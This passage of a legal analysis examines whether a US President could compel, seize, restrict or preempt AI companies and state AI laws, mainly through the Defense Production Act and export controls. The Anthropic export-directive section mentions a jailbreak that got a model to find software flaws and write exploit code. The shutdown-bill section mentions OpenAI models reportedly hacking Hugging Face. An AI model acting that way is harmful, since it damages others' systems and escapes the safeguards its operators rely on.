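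Retraining is harder for the government to defend. Its best argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Tamarack would argue that a model trained to behave differently is plainly a new product. Rozenshtein compares a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law for filling procedural gaps, so a President using the DPA would start from a stronger position. He would still face a First Amendment claim that training decisions are expression and that the order forces the company to express values it rejects. The courts have not settled that question, and the company could raise the claim even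 if the order fell in category one.

### Taking the weights and the data centres

Congress let the DPA's own seizure powers, in Title II, lapse in 1953. Two other seizure laws remain on the books.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which Jackson cited against Truman, lets the President seize a plant whose owner does not fill a military order. It covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to procure exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, an agency that no longer exists. The President must tell the company that he is using this section, and the government must pay fair compensation. A copy of Tamarack's weights for use on military computers might count as an article. Online access to the model looks more like a service, which section 18 does not cover.

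The law in Title 10 applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". If a company refuses a compulsory order, the President may take over a plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could readily be converted to do so, but he must pay the owner a fair rent. To show that the wartime condition is met, his lawyers would probably cite the fighting with Iran. That fighting had depleted American weapons stocks so far that President Trump used the DPA in June to rebuild them, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The law does not expressly require Congress to have declared war. Tamarack would reply that a data centre manufactures nothing and that Congress was writing about factories. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether the law covers data centres without deferring to the Pentagon.

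A seizure that met the conditions of either surviving law would be in category one. One that didn't would most likely be in category three, mainly because those laws allow seizure only after specific steps, and Jackson relied on the same kind of evidence against Truman. The lapse of Title II is weaker evidence. Letting a temporary power expire is closer to silence than to refusal, since neither chamber has to vote against anything. Congress's decision to renew other parts of the DPA dozens of times without restoring Title II is somewhat stronger evidence than the lapse itself. The President's best reply is that Congress never thought about model weights, so it has been silent about taking them. That is hard to reconcile with Jackson's description of the subject as the seizure of private property in general.

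Offering to pay Tamarack would not give the President authority to seize it. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment limits the government's power to take private property for public use by requiring "just compensation", and it gives the President no power of his own to take property. Justice Douglas reasoned in *Youngstown* that because only Congress can raise the money to pay for a seizure, only Congress can authorise one or ratify it afterwards. Justice Black added that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything when officials took their property unlawfully. An owner in that position therefore needs a court to stop the seizure, as the steel companies did.

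A President would have even less legal support for replacing Tamarack's chief executive. The DPA does not let a President change a private company's personnel, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. During a lawful seizure, officials could choose who ran the plant, but the board would still choose the head of the company. The government's strongest argument concerns security clearances. A contractor doing classified work needs a cleared senior executive, so the Pentagon can withhold such work from a company whose chief it will not clear. The board could keep its chief executive and give up the contracts.

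A President might instead want to shut down a dangerous model. Title I is a poor basis for that, because Congress wrote it to get goods and services to the government. In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The pending bill neither gives the President a shutdown power nor shows that Congress has refused him one. If it dies when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, that will also be weak evidence of a refusal, unless Congress has by then enacted a different remedy for the same danger, as it did for strikes in 1947.

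### Threats that never reach a court

The main objection to relying on Jackson's test is that a President may never have to issue the order. Rozenshtein argued in February that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Baker argues more generally that the mere availability of a possible legal power can be "sufficient leverage". By the time Rozenshtein wrote, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. A company that defies a DPA order risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expected that Anthropic, if it received one, would comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency order within days.

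Uncertainty can also favour the companies. Ward worries that large defence contractors will fight compulsory orders in court and delay a mobilisation for months or years. He wants the Pentagon to tell Congress which orders it expects to need, and Congress to authorise them in precise language. Precise statutes would make it harder for companies to resist lawful orders, and would also help people recognise unlawful threats.

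Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair. Citing three people familiar with the matter, the Washington Post reported that month that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others at the Pentagon had discussed threatening to use the DPA to get Nvidia's board to take Huang back. The dispute had little to do with military supply. An unnamed official said the law could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would cut its profits. The Pentagon replied that the discussions "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and President Trump said he had "convinced" its members.

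Neither Cook nor The Jerusalem Post describes anyone making a DPA threat to the board, so the episode is not evidence that one worked. But it illustrates a weakness in the test. No statute would authorise an order to replace a chief executive, but an order to prioritise military chips would probably be in category one. If officials threatened to issue the lawful order unless Nvidia replaced its chief executive, the company would have to prove an improper purpose. That would be difficult, because the Act lets the President decide what he "deems necessary or appropriate" for defence.

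Anthropic used Hegseth's threat as evidence of an improper purpose, but only after the government had punished it publicly and so given it a First Amendment claim. It took the company six months to win in the district court, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld the other designation. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that this ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

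## Can a President block access to AI models or override state AI laws?

Congress has given the executive broad power over exports, so a President who wants to block foreigners' access to an AI model starts close to Jackson's category one. Congress has given the President no general power to override state AI laws, and in 2025 it twice declined to override them itself.

### How export controls reach AI

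Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, the Commerce Department licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Unlike the Defense Production Act, ECRA has no expiry date. It covers knowledge as well as physical goods. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, this legally counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to releases to permanent residents.

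Commerce can impose a new export control without publishing a rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export as soon as it arrives. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly against chip sales to China, often before issuing a public restriction.

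Controlling chip exports is the settled use of these powers. Commerce has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China by public rule since October 2022, and it wrote to Nvidia as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A chip is an object that leaves the country, and Congress has authorised the President to control such exports, so a chip rule belongs in category one. Commerce tightened the rules again in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called this change the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

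President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also added the weights of some advanced models to the control list, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Lawyers differ on the rule's status. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. On either account, Commerce was not enforcing any control on AI models when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

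### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

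The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), former White House AI czar David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the findings minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

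At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

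Lutnick eased the ban in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and had promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable future models.

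### Weights, outputs and remote use

Lutnick relied on an ECRA provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Whether these authorities put the directive in category one depends on what Anthropic was exporting, and Rozenshtein considers the weights, the model's dangerous outputs and its remote use separately. Neither he nor the other lawyers who analysed the directive used Jackson's test, so the categories here are inferences from their readings of ECRA.

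The weights fit ECRA best, because they are the technology itself. Requiring a licence to send them abroad, or to show them to foreign engineers in California, would very probably fall in Jackson's category one. But it would do little about Lutnick's worry, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. It would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company might need to repair the safeguards.

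Dangerous outputs are a harder case because ECRA's definition of technology includes information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a controlled item. If Fable helped a foreign user build a controlled hacking tool, its answer might itself count as technology, and a directive limited to such answers could fairly be placed in category one. Lutnick's letter instead restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item they would help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that the answers did not exist yet, and that BIS does not regard potential access to technology as a release. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones.

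The argument that remote use is an export is the weakest. When someone in Toronto types a question and Fable replies, no weights or source code cross the border. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that those opinions were still on the agency's website in June.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility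 of laborious copying doesn't matter for object code, it is hard to see why it should for a chatbot.

The directive's worldwide scope was another weakness. The military-intelligence regulation concerns certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the licence requirement also covered Canadians. Commerce could answer that a user in Canada might pass the model's answers on to one of those countries. Mayer Brown accepted that Fable's reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person.

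Commerce may also have skipped part of ECRA's process for identifying emerging technologies, which includes interagency review and public notice. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

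A directive limited to the weights would therefore fall in category one. The one Lutnick sent probably fits category two better, at least for remote users, because Congress had neither granted nor denied power over remote use. The President has more independent authority here than Truman had over steel mills, since the stated danger was foreign military intelligence. But the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, and the directive mostly affected ordinary customers. A judge might also require clearer authorization from Congress under the major questions doctrine, although *Learning Resources* left the doctrine's reach in foreign affairs unsettled.

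Relying on the emergency-powers statute IEEPA instead could leave the President worse off. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA expressly exempts "informational materials", and if a model's answers qualify, an IEEPA order blocking them would be in category three.

### Does the Remote Access Security Act show that the power was missing?

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369–22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the President controls under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). In US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including a cloud service, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The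 bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needed more authority. That gives one chamber's vote too much weight, because House members may have wanted to clarify BIS's existing authority rather than expand it. The bill's failure also would not put a directive like Lutnick's in category three. The old BIS opinions are better evidence that BIS lacked the power, since it had no obvious reason to understate its own authority.

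In November 2026, Commerce went ahead without the bill and restricted China's remote access to advanced computing power, according to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026). Commerce evidently thinks ECRA already gives it some control over remote access. But renting out computing power is a different service from answering a question, so even a lawful rule on rentals would not settle whether answering a question is an export.

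### Getting a court to decide

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, built its product on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the government's authority under ECRA (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the case produced no ruling on the directive's legality.

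Legion would have struggled in court even with a strong argument about what the statute means. Congress exempted actions under ECRA from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging an agency. *Loper Bright* rests on those provisions, so its rule against deferring to agencies would not apply directly.

A company can still bring a constitutional claim, such as one based on free speech. It can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court limited that argument to cases in which an agency also violates a specific statutory prohibition. ECRA does not specifically prohibit controls on remote use. An export directive in category two could therefore stay in force even if most judges would conclude that ECRA does not authorize it.

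### Agreements that companies sign

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the President could not have created such a requirement in this order, because he invoked no statute.

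The administration reportedly completed the testing framework in early August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

Jackson's test is of little use for arrangements like these because it concerns the President's power to command, and he needs no statute to accept a promise. A company that has agreed to delay a model has no order to challenge, and its customers usually have no right to get the model sooner. The agreement also gives the President no new legal power, so if the company changes its mind, he can rely only on the statutes he already had.

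But companies may agree to the voluntary scheme because they fear a letter like the one Anthropic received. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary system of preapproval. Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing when he said, according to S&P Global, that developers now knew BIS could restrict a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary route. The strength of that threat depends partly on whether ECRA covers remote use, which is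 unresolved.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Constitution, a treaty or an act of Congress can do this, and so can a regulation that Congress has empowered an agency to make. A President's order with no such authority behind it cannot. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. He did not declare any of them void. Instead he gave instructions to federal agencies:

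- The Attorney General was to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* expected Colorado and California to be the likeliest targets.
- Commerce was to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
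- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make a model alter truthful answers.

He also told his advisers to prepare a bill that would preempt state AI laws. This request is some evidence against any claim that he could already preempt those laws on his own, though, like a pending bill, it does not prove that he lacked the power.

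Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. Senate leaders turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In December supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out. Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress by December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

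The July vote is useful evidence against the order's funding conditions because the Senate rejected a very similar measure. It is weaker evidence than the 1947 vote on seizing plants because Congress did not enact a different remedy for the same problem, the House had voted the other way, and senators opposed the ban for various reasons. The omission from the defence bill is weaker still, since neither chamber voted on it separately.

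### Could the President displace a state law himself?

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the closest precedent. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners because officials had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who was on death row for murder, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

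The Court applied Jackson's test explicitly and put Bush's order in category three. The Senate had ratified the relevant treaties on the understanding that they would not take effect as domestic law on their own, so the President could not give them that effect by himself. A President who declared Colorado's AI law void would have less support than Bush, who was trying to meet a treaty obligation. Because the President has no power of his own over domestic commerce, he would lose whether a court treated Congress's votes in 2025 as silence (category two) or refusal (category three).

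The administration argues that the December order only directs agencies to use powers they already have. This is convincing for the task force, since the Attorney General can bring lawsuits and a state law remains in force until a judge blocks it. But the lawsuits would be hard to win. One theory is that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it had large effects on producers elsewhere. Free-speech claims against laws that compel companies to publish information may do better.

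The defence is less convincing for the funding conditions. In 2017 President Trump ordered officials to deny federal grants to "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. His lawyers again argued that the order only told officials to act consistently with the law. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument 2–1. The majority reasoned that a phrase about following the law could not save an order whose plain terms required something unlawful. It applied *Youngstown* and held that the President could not withhold the money without authority from Congress, which controls federal spending. Congress had also repeatedly considered and rejected similar legislation, which the majority counted against him.

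The December order is more limited. It targets particular funds and requires most agencies only to determine whether they may add conditions. If Commerce can show that the 2021 broadband statute lets it refuse money because of a state's AI laws, the condition falls in category one. If it cannot, the reasoning in *San Francisco* points to category three, and the Senate's 99–1 vote is further evidence for that. *San Francisco* binds federal trial courts in California but not in Colorado, which is in another circuit.

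The FCC and FTC cannot preempt state law on the President's instructions alone. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot displace state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it". Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, which does not obviously cover language models. The FTC does have authority over deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. But a policy statement only explains how the FTC reads its statute, and since *Loper Bright* judges do not have to accept that reading.
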